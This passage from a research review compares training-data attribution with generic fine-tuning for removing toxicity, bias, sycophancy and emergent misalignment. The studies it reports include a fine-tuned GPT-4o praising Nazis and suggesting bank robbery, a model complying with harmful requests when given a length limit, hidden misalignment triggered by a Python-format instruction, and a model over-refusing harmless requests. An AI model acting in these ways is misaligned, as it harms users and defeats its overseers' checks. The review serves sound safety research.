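Influence estimates can also help find training examples that contradict the misleading pattern, such as waterbirds on land. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses self-influence to look for these exceptions without group labels. Self-influence estimates how much worse a model would do on an example if that example had been missing from its training data. It should be high for exceptions, because training on the other examples leads the model to get them wrong.

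Ordinary self-influence worked badly because a fully trained model has also learned what waterbirds on land have in common with other waterbirds. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated it after only five passes through the data, when models rely more on the easily learned but misleading feature, and used a loss that strengthened this reliance. They then fine-tuned the original model with extra emphasis on the highest-scoring examples. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68.7% to 87.6%. On a set of faces with misleading links between age and gender, accuracy on the minority groups rose only from 53.5% to 56.0%.

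### Does tracing improve accuracy or save labels?

D3M's small lead over last-layer retraining required much more computing. To get their TRAK scores, Jain and colleagues trained 100 models on half the data each, roughly the work of 50 full training runs. Last-layer retraining takes one ordinary run and a quick refit. Both methods use group labels only for the validation set, so D3M doesn't reduce the labeling needed in this comparison. None of these studies gave the competing methods equal computing, and a developer with enough computing for 50 training runs could tune balancing or group DRO much more thoroughly.

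Jung and colleagues found that last-layer retraining is not enough when the bias is severe, because the earlier layers become biased too. Adjusting the whole network worked better in their tests, which is a reason to correct more of the model, but not necessarily to trace its training data.

The case for tracing is stronger when group labels are unavailable. Without them, automatic D3M averaged 79.0%, close to group DRO with full labels. But simpler signals may work about as well. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags training images by how a trained model responds to small perturbations, then rebalances the data. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, almost matching automatic D3M's 81.0%, though a single training run on one dataset is only suggestive. The method flagged about twice as many images as it should have, yet most of the benefit remained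 because giving extra weight to a few ordinary photographs does little harm, so rebalancing may not need the precision that tracing offers.

Tracing can also inherit the bias it is supposed to find. Shubham, Sastry and Ap (2026) show in *An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution* that misleading features can distort attribution scores. Their method, first presented at a workshop in 2025, supplements these scores with a written description of the bias. They derive the description from a small validation set, which they label using existing records or a model that can interpret images. They then delete training images that both match the description and have harmful scores, and retrain.

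Shubham and colleagues report better average and worst-group accuracy than earlier attribution-based methods. This compares tracing methods with each other, so it doesn't show that tracing beats balancing. If a model can label the validation set automatically, a developer could also use those labels for last-layer retraining. That weakens the argument that tracing is worthwhile because labels are expensive.

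Standard debiasing still depends on choosing the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) finds that a performance gap between two groups is not enough reason to balance them, because sometimes the best way to make a model fairer to one set of groups is to balance a different set. For instance, a developer who sees a classifier fail on older women might decide to balance the data by age and gender, when the misleading feature is the lighting in the women's photographs. Identifying that feature could help a great deal, even if the developer never learns which training photographs caused the model to rely on it.

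## Does acting on traced text beat generic fine-tuning of language models?

Few researchers have compared corrections to a language model's pretraining data with generic fine-tuning, because testing such a correction means training the model again. Coalson, Bae and colleagues made the most direct comparison available in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), where they tried to reduce toxicity (insults, threats, slurs and similar language).

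### Deleting traced documents

Their first attempt mostly failed. They trained Pythia-160M, an open research model with 160 million weights, on 1 billion tokens of web pages. They took toxic sentence completions from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark and used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training document made those completions more likely. Then they deleted the documents with the highest estimates and retrained the model.

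Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a story passage fell by 13%.

Filtering out documents flagged by an ordinary toxicity classifier worked better than deleting the traced ones. It reduced the same model's toxicity by about 39% and slightly improved perplexity. But the team replaced the filtered documents with clean text, whereas deleting the traced ones left a smaller training set. They also didn't try deleting random documents, so some of the lost fluency may come from halving the data.

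### From documents to tokens

Many documents scored high because of punctuation and words like "the", which help a model write any text, toxic or not. IF-GUIDE therefore subtracts the influence on harmless completions from the influence on toxic ones, a method called differential attribution. Suppose that one occurrence of "the" scores 5 for toxic completions and 5 for harmless ones, while an insult scores 4 and 1. "The" has the higher toxic score, but after the subtraction it scores 0 and the insult scores 3.

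Because whole-document scores dilute the signal from a few telling words, IF-GUIDE also scores each token separately. A document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its influence score splits in the same way. For token *j*:

*S*ⱼ = −(*g*_toxic − *g*_harmless)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*ⱼ

Here *g*_toxic and *g*_harmless are the average gradients of the log-probability of the toxic and harmless completions, and *L*ⱼ is the loss on token *j*. A positive score marks a token that favours toxic completions.

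Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens did not work well, so the team added a selection procedure. It keeps only tokens with scores in the top 1% and ranks documents by the number of these tokens they contain and their total score. It then goes down the list, taking each of these tokens and one neighbour on either side, until it has selected 2% of the corpus.

The last change is to penalise the chosen tokens instead of deleting them, by flipping the sign of their loss:

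loss = −Σ log *p*(other tokens) + λ Σ log *p*(chosen tokens)

With λ = 1, the penalty is as strong as the ordinary training signal, but it lowers the probability of the text instead of raising it. The penalty adds log *p* to the loss, which training minimizes. For example, lowering an insult's probability from 0.2 to 0.01 reduces log *p* from −1.6 to −4.6.

The method works only within a narrow range of settings. On a model with 410 million weights, the toxicity score was 0.14 with one neighbour on each side, 0.44 with none and 0.48 with two. When λ was above 1, the score rose past 0.80 and the model tended to repeat the same tokens endlessly.

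### Comparison with standard corrections

Coalson and colleagues compared IF-GUIDE with four corrections that use no attribution. The word filter removed documents containing words on the Shutterstock list that C4's builders used. The toxicity filter removed documents that the classifier Detoxify flagged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the generic fine-tuning in this comparison, trained the finished model on pairs of toxic and harmless completions. Reward-guided decoding left the model unchanged and used a separate reward model to steer each word the model generated.

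The table gives results for Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. The model generated 25 completions for each prompt, and Detoxify scored the toxicity of each one from 0 to 1. The toxicity figures are the highest score for each prompt, averaged across prompts. Lower perplexity and higher last-word accuracy are better.

| Correction | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, harmless prompts | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
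|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.811 | 0.360 | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word filter | 0.458 | 0.621 | 0.294 | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity filter | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.660 | 0.215 | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| Reward-guided decoding | 0.162 | 0.275 | 0.048 | – | 52.2% |
| IF-GUIDE | 0.118 | 0.160 | 0.076 | 22.2 | 46.4% |
| IF-GUIDE and DPO | 0.097 | 0.133 | 0.061 | 22.6 | 45.8% |
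| IF-GUIDE and reward-guided decoding | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.018 | – | 47.4% |

IF-GUIDE left about a quarter as much toxicity as DPO. Reward-guided decoding came much closer to IF-GUIDE and did better than it on harmless prompts, but it makes the model slower to use.

The intervention also made the models less fluent. Perplexity rose by 19% in Pythia-1B and 29% in Llama-3.2-1B, similar to the increase that Coalson and colleagues had considered significant damage when they deleted half of the traced documents. It rose by only 4% in Pythia-160M. The researchers suspect that the larger models lost more fluency because 1 billion tokens is very little training data for them.

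The test also favoured IF-GUIDE. The completions used for tracing came from another part of the same benchmark, and Detoxify both labelled them and graded the results. The team tuned IF-GUIDE's settings but took DPO's from earlier work. On AttaQ, a set of questions meant to provoke unsafe answers, Pythia-1B still scored much lower with IF-GUIDE (0.130) than with DPO (0.316). On BOLD, a set of prompts for detecting demographic bias, it scored 0.094 with IF-GUIDE and 0.095 with DPO. DPO may have done well there because its training pairs and BOLD's prompts both come from Wikipedia.

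IF-GUIDE worked better as a form of fine-tuning. It took models that had finished ordinary pretraining and trained them with the penalty on up to 800 million more tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5% and last-word accuracy fell by at most 1.4%. About half of those tokens were enough for most of the benefit.

The largest reduction was in Pythia-2.8B, a model pretrained on a different corpus, the Pile. Coalson and colleagues penalised tokens in their own collection of web pages, which they had chosen with the help of Pythia-1B, and did not search the Pile. The Pile contains similar pages, but the correction did not depend on finding the particular documents that had made this model toxic.

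IF-GUIDE may also suppress toxicity rather than keep the model from learning it. The researchers found a direction in Pythia-1B's internal activity that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones, then added or subtracted it while the model wrote. After IF-GUIDE, adding the direction changed nothing, but subtracting it raised the toxicity score to 1.0. They conclude that the model had learned to use this direction to suppress toxicity, at least in part. On Pythia-410M, adversarial prompts produced toxic output 22% of the time after IF-GUIDE and about 40% of the time after DPO.

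### Was it the tracing or the penalty?

IF-GUIDE differs from the toxicity filter in both how it chooses text and what it does with that text, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of how the text is chosen. The missing experiment is one in which an ordinary toxicity classifier chooses the tokens and they are penalised in the same way as in IF-GUIDE.

Coalson and colleagues ran part of this comparison on Pythia-410M. They set λ to 0, so the model did not learn to predict the traced tokens. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores. The uncorrected model scored 0.571.

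| How the text was chosen | Removed or ignored | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.356 (whole documents) | No published result |
| Influence scores | 0.30 (tokens) | 0.14 (tokens) |

About a quarter of IF-GUIDE's advantage over the filter came from ignoring the traced tokens, and the rest came from penalising them. Coalson and colleagues take the gain from ignoring tokens as evidence that influence scores find harmful text better than standard classifiers do. But that gain might come from finer targeting, since the filter removed whole documents while IF-GUIDE ignored individual tokens.

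Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show that finer targeting helps even without influence scores. To make models that knew little about medicine but still knew biology, they trained low-compute classifiers to label medical documents or medical tokens, then pretrained models without the labelled text. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology knowledge. In their largest models (1.8 billion weights), filtering tokens made training on medical text about 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for filtering documents. The advantage of finer targeting is a plausible explanation for the gap between 0.356 and 0.30, though medical knowledge is not a disposition and toxicity may behave differently.

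*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing experiment. The researchers trained a nearly finished model, OLMo 1B, on 4 billion more tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit posts with toxic content. A standard classifier marked the toxic sentences. In one version the model read those sentences but did not learn to predict them, and in another the training penalised it for predicting the most clearly toxic ones.

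Both versions wrote much less toxic text than a model trained normally on the same posts, and were better at recognising toxicity. The penalty slightly worsened perplexity on harmless Reddit posts, which was 17.9, compared with 17.1 when the model only ignored the toxic sentences. Penalising sentences that were only possibly toxic made the model slightly worse, so penalties require more accurate labels than ignoring sentences does.

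Neither version was less toxic than the original OLMo 1B, whose developers had already filtered its training data heavily. IF-GUIDE made toxic models much less toxic with similar or less further training. This could mean that influence scores are a better way to choose targets, but the penalties also differ. Wang and colleagues used −log(1 − *p*), which is only about 0.01 when a token's probability is 0.01, so lowering the probability further gains little. The log *p* in IF-GUIDE falls without limit as *p* approaches zero, which makes the penalty stronger and may be why IF-GUIDE becomes unstable when λ is too high.

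In November 2026, Matlin and colleagues still listed as open whether IF-GUIDE would beat lightweight token classifiers given the same total resources, and whether what it found would carry over to a new corpus. Scoring 1 billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B would take 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Shortcuts and a smaller stand-in model reduced this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens selected using the smallest model worked about as well as those selected using the others. Coalson and colleagues still consider the method impractical for commercial models with trillions of training tokens.

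### Rewriting the traced answers

A developer can also keep a traced prompt in the fine-tuning data and replace its answer. Luo and colleagues compared this with deleting examples and with doubling their weight, using the influence scores described earlier to try to increase abstention.

The researchers used four models of 1 to 7 billion weights and 64,000 fine-tuning examples. For each model, they took the 1,600 examples (2.5%) that should encourage abstention most and the 1,600 that should discourage it most. They applied each correction to both groups and to random examples, then retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

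Deleting or upweighting the traced examples had weak, inconsistent effects. Deleting examples that supposedly encouraged abstention sometimes increased abstention, and changing the weights or the number of examples produced no consistent pattern.

Rewriting the original answers worked much better. The researchers replaced them with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer", drawn from 80 templates. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model then declined to answer.

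| Model | Original data | Random answers rewritten | Answers that encouraged abstention rewritten | Answers that discouraged abstention rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting 3,200 examples had a larger effect than rewriting 1,600, and replacing the answers with ones that encouraged compliance made the models decline less often. The models did start to decline some answerable questions. For OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 68–71%, although overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

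These results support using tracing to choose which examples to rewrite, but not to find a cause and remove it. If the examples that discouraged abstention were the reason the model abstained too little, deleting them should have helped, but it didn't. Rewriting also worked on examples that supposedly already encouraged abstention. Influence scores seem to have found prompts where training on a new answer would change the model a lot, whatever effect the old answer had.

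A developer might find such prompts without tracing. Luo and colleagues tried several other ways to choose examples for OLMo2-1B, including TRAK and simple gradient similarity, but none raised abstention as much as EK-FAC. One method picked the prompts that the model's internal activity most strongly marked as unanswerable. It did little to increase abstention, probably because many of those prompts were already answered with refusals. A developer could skip prompts that already have refusals, but the researchers did not test this.

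The experiment also did not include a comparison with generic fine-tuning, which would mean adding 1,600 new unanswerable questions with suitable refusals. Rewriting random answers is a weaker alternative because it teaches the model to decline arbitrary questions. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting traced examples works better than rewriting random ones, but not that a developer needs to trace anything.

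Tracing may take less computation than it first appears, because rankings calculated with OLMo2-1B also beat random selection on the three other models. But abstention rose mainly for the kinds of question used in the tracing. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting traced examples often did worse than rewriting random ones. Such a narrow effect is useful if the developer wants a precise change, but not if a bias appears in situations that nobody thought to include.

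The same method made OLMo2-7B refuse more harmful requests, but with a larger side effect. Rewriting the examples that encouraged safe refusals raised its score on one set of attempts to bypass its safety training from 0.79 to 0.88. But its score on harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Rewriting random examples instead lowered that score only to 0.50.

### Social bias

There is much less evidence on social bias. No published study appears to have traced a stereotype in a current language model, corrected the traced text, and compared the result with generic fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues studied refusals and only incidentally measured performance on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes in question answering. OLMo2-7B scored 0.368 before the rewriting and 0.365 or 0.371 afterwards.

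Older research shows that generic debiasing methods leave room for improvement. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested five of them on four early models, including GPT-2. One was counterfactual data augmentation, which trains the model further on ordinary sentences with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. After this training, GPT-2 preferred the gender stereotype 64.0% of the time, up from 62.7%, on a test where 50% means no preference. It also became worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 30.2 to 35.3.

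Another method removes a gender direction from the model's internal activity, much like projection in word embeddings. It reduced the preference to 56.1% but more than doubled perplexity, to 65.5. A model that chose at random would score a perfect 50%, so some of this improvement may only reflect the model getting worse at language. The most consistent method, Self-Debias, requires no training. It prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, then makes the words the model favours under that prompt less likely in its normal output.

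In *Mitigating Bias for Question Answering Models by Tracking Bias Influence*, Ma, Kao and colleagues (2023) use "influence" to mean the effect of one answer on another, and do not trace bias to training data. They place one question and its answer before another question in the prompt, and check whether the model's answer to the second question becomes more stereotyped. If it does, they treat the first answer as biased and train the model against giving it.

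It also did not clearly beat counterfactual data augmentation. The table gives the average size of the bias across religion, race and gender, where 0 is ideal. A question is clear if the accompanying text contains the answer.

| Model type and question | No correction | Word swapping | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks an answer, unclear | 12.3 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Picks an answer, clear | 19.0 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
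| Writes an answer, unclear | 19.7 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Writes an answer, clear | 23.5 | 7.1 | 10.4 |

The newer method's main advantage was that it worked with all nine kinds of bias in the test. Word swapping was available for only three, because it needs a list of words to swap.

By 2026, researchers were also using influence functions to look for the sources of biased political and historical answers in large language models. The right correction could depend heavily on the source. If a model gives a distorted account of a poorly documented region because it learned from state propaganda, a developer could remove or penalise that text. If the model is guessing because it has seen too little, the developer would need to add reliable documents. So far this work is about diagnosis, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether it leads to better corrections.

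The nearest substitute for such a test comes from Coalson and colleagues, who regraded the BOLD completions with a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, which includes stereotyping. Pythia-1B scored 0.171 without correction, 0.063 with IF-GUIDE and 0.055 with DPO, so generic fine-tuning did slightly better. But the classifier measures hostility rather than how groups are represented, so a model that made every nurse a woman could still get a perfect score.

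IF-GUIDE's penalty would also be a poor fit for the nurse habit. A developer who wants no slurs can push their probability towards zero, but pushing down "she" after "nurse" could leave a model that writes only about male nurses. Rewriting the pronouns in some of the traced stories would give more control over the balance, though the developer would still have to find out by experiment how many to rewrite.

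## Can a bad habit from fine-tuning be removed by finding the examples behind it?

Tracing a bad habit to its training examples is most likely to work in fine-tuning. A fine-tuning set usually holds thousands of examples, compared with billions of documents in pretraining, so a developer can realistically score them all, delete some and retrain. Since 2025 researchers have run this experiment mostly on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples of one narrow kind makes a model behave badly in general.

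### How a narrow lesson spreads

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including law, mathematics and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Misalignment can also result from reward hacking, which the next section covers.

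The OpenAI team looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The top one, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models.

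Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so training on insecure code makes the model act more like a villain in other ways too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that such training may also make the characters a model can play less distinct from one another.

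On this account, the misbehaviour comes from both the fine-tuning examples and the pretraining text that taught the model about villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for the pretraining source in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that caused misalignment in four open models. The top documents were full of villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. These results don't show whether a model pretrained without villain stories would resist misalignment.

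### Ranking examples by an internal direction

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A trait such as flattery often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find such a direction, known as a persona vector, from nothing more than a written description of the trait. The developer collects answers that show the trait and answers that do not, then subtracts one average from the other:

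*v* = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

The vector can then rank training examples. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare two quick ways of doing so. Let *a*(*x*, *y*) be the activations for prompt *x* and training answer *y*, and let *y*′ be the answer that the model would give by itself:

- Vector filter: *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*)
- Projection difference: *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

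Suppose one training answer scores 5 for flattery where the model's own answer scores 4.8, and another scores 3 where the model's own answer scores 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher. Projection difference subtracts the model's own score, which gives 0.2 and 3, so it ranks the second example higher. Training on the second example would change the model more.

Neither score takes account of how training changes the weights. Concept Influence does, by putting the direction into the influence function. The measured behaviour becomes the strength of the trait in a test answer, *f*ᵥ = *v* · *a*(test), and the score of a training example *z* is:

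−∇*f*ᵥ(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

With the minus sign, a high score predicts that giving *z* more weight would strengthen the trait. The two quick scores are rough versions of this formula, and Kowal and colleagues derive them in four steps:

1. Ignore curvature, as gradient similarity does.
2. Ignore the fact that a change in the weights affects the test text and the training text differently. What remains is how far training on *z* would push the activations along *v*.
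3. Estimate that push from the gap between the training answer's activations and those of the model's own answer. This gives projection difference.
4. Leave out the model's own answer, which saves generating one for every example. This gives the vector filter.

A direction is useful mainly because it does not depend on the wording of one answer. One misaligned model, asked about revenge, recommended buying a weapon and padded the advice with remarks about identity checks and free speech. When Kowal and colleagues traced that answer with ordinary influence functions, the top features in the training data concerned legal terms, tax relief and food, whereas with Concept Influence they concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

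### Deleting the bad half of a dataset

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, deleted the highest-scoring ones, retrained the models, and had another model grade the answers for "evil" and for sycophancy (flattering the user or giving in to them).

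Deleting highly ranked examples usually made the models much less evil. Training only on the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on everything. For example, Qwen had an evil score near 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, and about ten times that after training on only the top-ranked examples.

Concept Influence was the best method for reducing evil in Qwen on all four datasets. The ranking was less clear in other cases, with projection difference doing best against Qwen's sycophancy on two datasets and the plain vector filter often working well for Llama. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to invert the curvature matrix.

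The quick scores worked poorly on the maths mistakes. Projection difference became less reliable than influence functions, and the vector filter sometimes missed the harmful examples altogether. Presumably nothing in a single wrong sum registers as evil in the model, even though training on enough of them makes the model more evil. A person reading the data would also be least likely to connect these examples with the problem, so influence functions, though slower, are most useful here.

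The team also tried a set of ordinary conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on all of them raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Some of that difference may come from using less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of training.

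A simpler alternative to all these scores is to have a language model read and judge each example. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, included this method in a test on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to select 6,000 examples to delete, then retrained on the rest.

| Method of choosing | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
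|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Label saying which dataset each example came from | 6,000 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC barely beat chance, while the judge did as well as a perfect record of where each example came from. So when the bad examples are openly bad, a developer can find them by reading, or without reading if the source of each example was recorded.

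### A few hundred good examples

Wang and colleagues also tried correcting a model without removing the bad examples. They took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Training instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

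Tracing the habit to its examples would have meant scoring all 6,000 insecure programs and repeating the original fine-tuning without the worst of them. It could hardly have done better than 0.1% on the standard test questions, so it would add little for this purpose.

The source mattered more for the original habit of writing insecure code. The model realigned on good health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned on secure code. The team suggests that good data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour, while good data from the same field does more to undo the original training. A developer has to know that insecure code was the source in order to choose secure code for realignment, but does not need to know which programs caused the habit.

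Knowing the source also helps in checking whether the correction worked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the realignment with up to 10,000 good conversations. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, which made the prompts resemble the insecure programming tasks, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often. The rate was still low, at 0.41%, but a tester who did not know about the insecure code would have had no reason to try that instruction.

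The leftover misbehaviour was much larger when good and bad data were mixed from the start. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in a question about being bored, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When insecure code made up 20% of a training set of otherwise ordinary conversations, the rate was below 0.4% on standard prompts and 22.3% with the Python instruction.

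It is hard to say how much bad data is safe to leave in, because standard prompts may miss misalignment. Using such prompts, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code they saw it only when 75% of the data was bad. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. It may be a better warning than the model's answers, since the developer doesn't have to guess the right prompt.

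### Filtering 30,000 preference pairs

Researchers deliberately spoiled the training data for the misaligned models above. Two other studies look at faults that appeared by accident in the Allen Institute's open models. Both concern DPO, a form of preference training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model began to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. It refused a request to spread false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words". Before DPO, it had refused both versions.

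To trace the change, they collected 150 prompts of this kind, subtracted the activations for the answers before DPO from those for the answers after it, and averaged the results to get a direction for the new behaviour. They then calculated a similar difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched that direction.

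The top pairs made sense to a human reader. In each, the prompt asked for something crude or explicit, the preferred answer supplied it and the rejected answer refused. The researchers then changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
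| Delete all pairs with an answer from the four most implicated models | 84% |

Deletion had little effect on general ability, while swapping slightly reduced the model's score on school maths. At 30,000 pairs, the ranking also beat a language-model judge and a gradient-based method, though both did better for the smallest deletion. Once built, the ranking cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient-based method.

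The 84% result relied on a record of which of 20 language models wrote each answer. It isn't directly comparable with the 63%, because deleting four models' answers would remove more than a third of the pairs if all 20 contributed equally, compared with 8% for the 30,000. Each way of ranking the pairs also pointed to a different four models, and 84% is the result for the most successful set. Still, this simple rule produced a large improvement, and it requires only the record and a rough idea of which models to suspect.

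Xiao and Aranguri compared ways of choosing pairs. They did not test whether adding a few hundred well-chosen refusals after DPO would have corrected the fault as easily as good data corrected GPT-4o.

### When 60,000 are not enough

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the same tracing method on the newer OLMo 3 7B's habit of giving in to users, without success. They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

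Deleting up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs did not make the model less sycophantic. A second method of finding sycophantic pairs also failed. Training on the 25,000 pairs it ranked highest made the model at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones.

Reading the data did not help either, because the labels appeared to discourage sycophancy. Only 11 pairs included a user correcting a fact, and the preferred answer never gave in wrongly in any of them. According to a language-model judge, preferred answers agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones did (5.9% and 6.4%). When only one of the two answers accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

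Blank and colleagues traced the fault to the models that wrote the answers. For half of the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The idea is that the student learns from the gap in quality. But DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. If *p*_C and *p*_R are the probabilities that the two teachers give to an answer *y*, the reward that best explains the labels is:

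ln[*p*_C(*y*) / *p*_R(*y*)]

The student therefore learns to resemble the large model and differ from the small one in every respect, including how readily it gives in to pressure. The large model gave in about 22 times as often as the small one. The student can learn this habit even if no single training pair shows a model giving in, because the ordinary wording of each pair can carry a trace of it.

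The researchers tested the explanation by having other teachers answer the same prompts and training 15 new models. The table shows how often each model gave in. Before DPO, the student gave in 12.5% of the time.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | First teacher | Second teacher | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
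| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B was sycophantic far more often than Qwen3-32B but passed on less sycophancy, because the teacher it was paired with was sycophantic too. Across all the pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Six other training methods that contrast preferred answers with rejected ones produced at least as much sycophancy as the model's original DPO. Training only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase.

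Swapping the labels (last row of the table) brought the rate down to 0.6%, but the student also learned to resemble a tiny model, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 58% to 39%. Part of that fall reflects the style of its replies, since a fifth ran out of space before naming an option, but only about half of the rest were right. The habit also remained common when the user named a particular wrong answer. In those cases, the model trained on swapped labels still gave in 82% of the time, compared with about 97% before DPO.

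The more practical remedy is to choose teachers that are about equally sycophantic, or to draw answers from a large and varied pool. Half of OLMo 3's preference data came from such a pool, and training on that half alone gave a sycophancy rate of 21%. In Tülu 3 8B, another open model, the official preference training used a varied pool and lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that training data with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%.

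This remedy depends on knowing the source, but the useful information was the names of two models, which ranking examples would not have revealed. The experiments covered only one form of sycophancy in student models with 7 to 8 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

### Telling a sparse source from a diffuse one

OLMo 2's problem with harmful requests came from fairly few training examples, while OLMo 3's sycophancy was spread across many. A developer needs to know which kind of source a habit has before committing to a search. Deleting data at random can't distinguish the two, because a habit can survive it in either case. Blank and colleagues discarded over 70% of OLMo 3's preference pairs at random without reducing the sycophancy. In the financial-advice test, where the source was as well defined as possible, deleting half of the data at random also left most of the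 misalignment in place.

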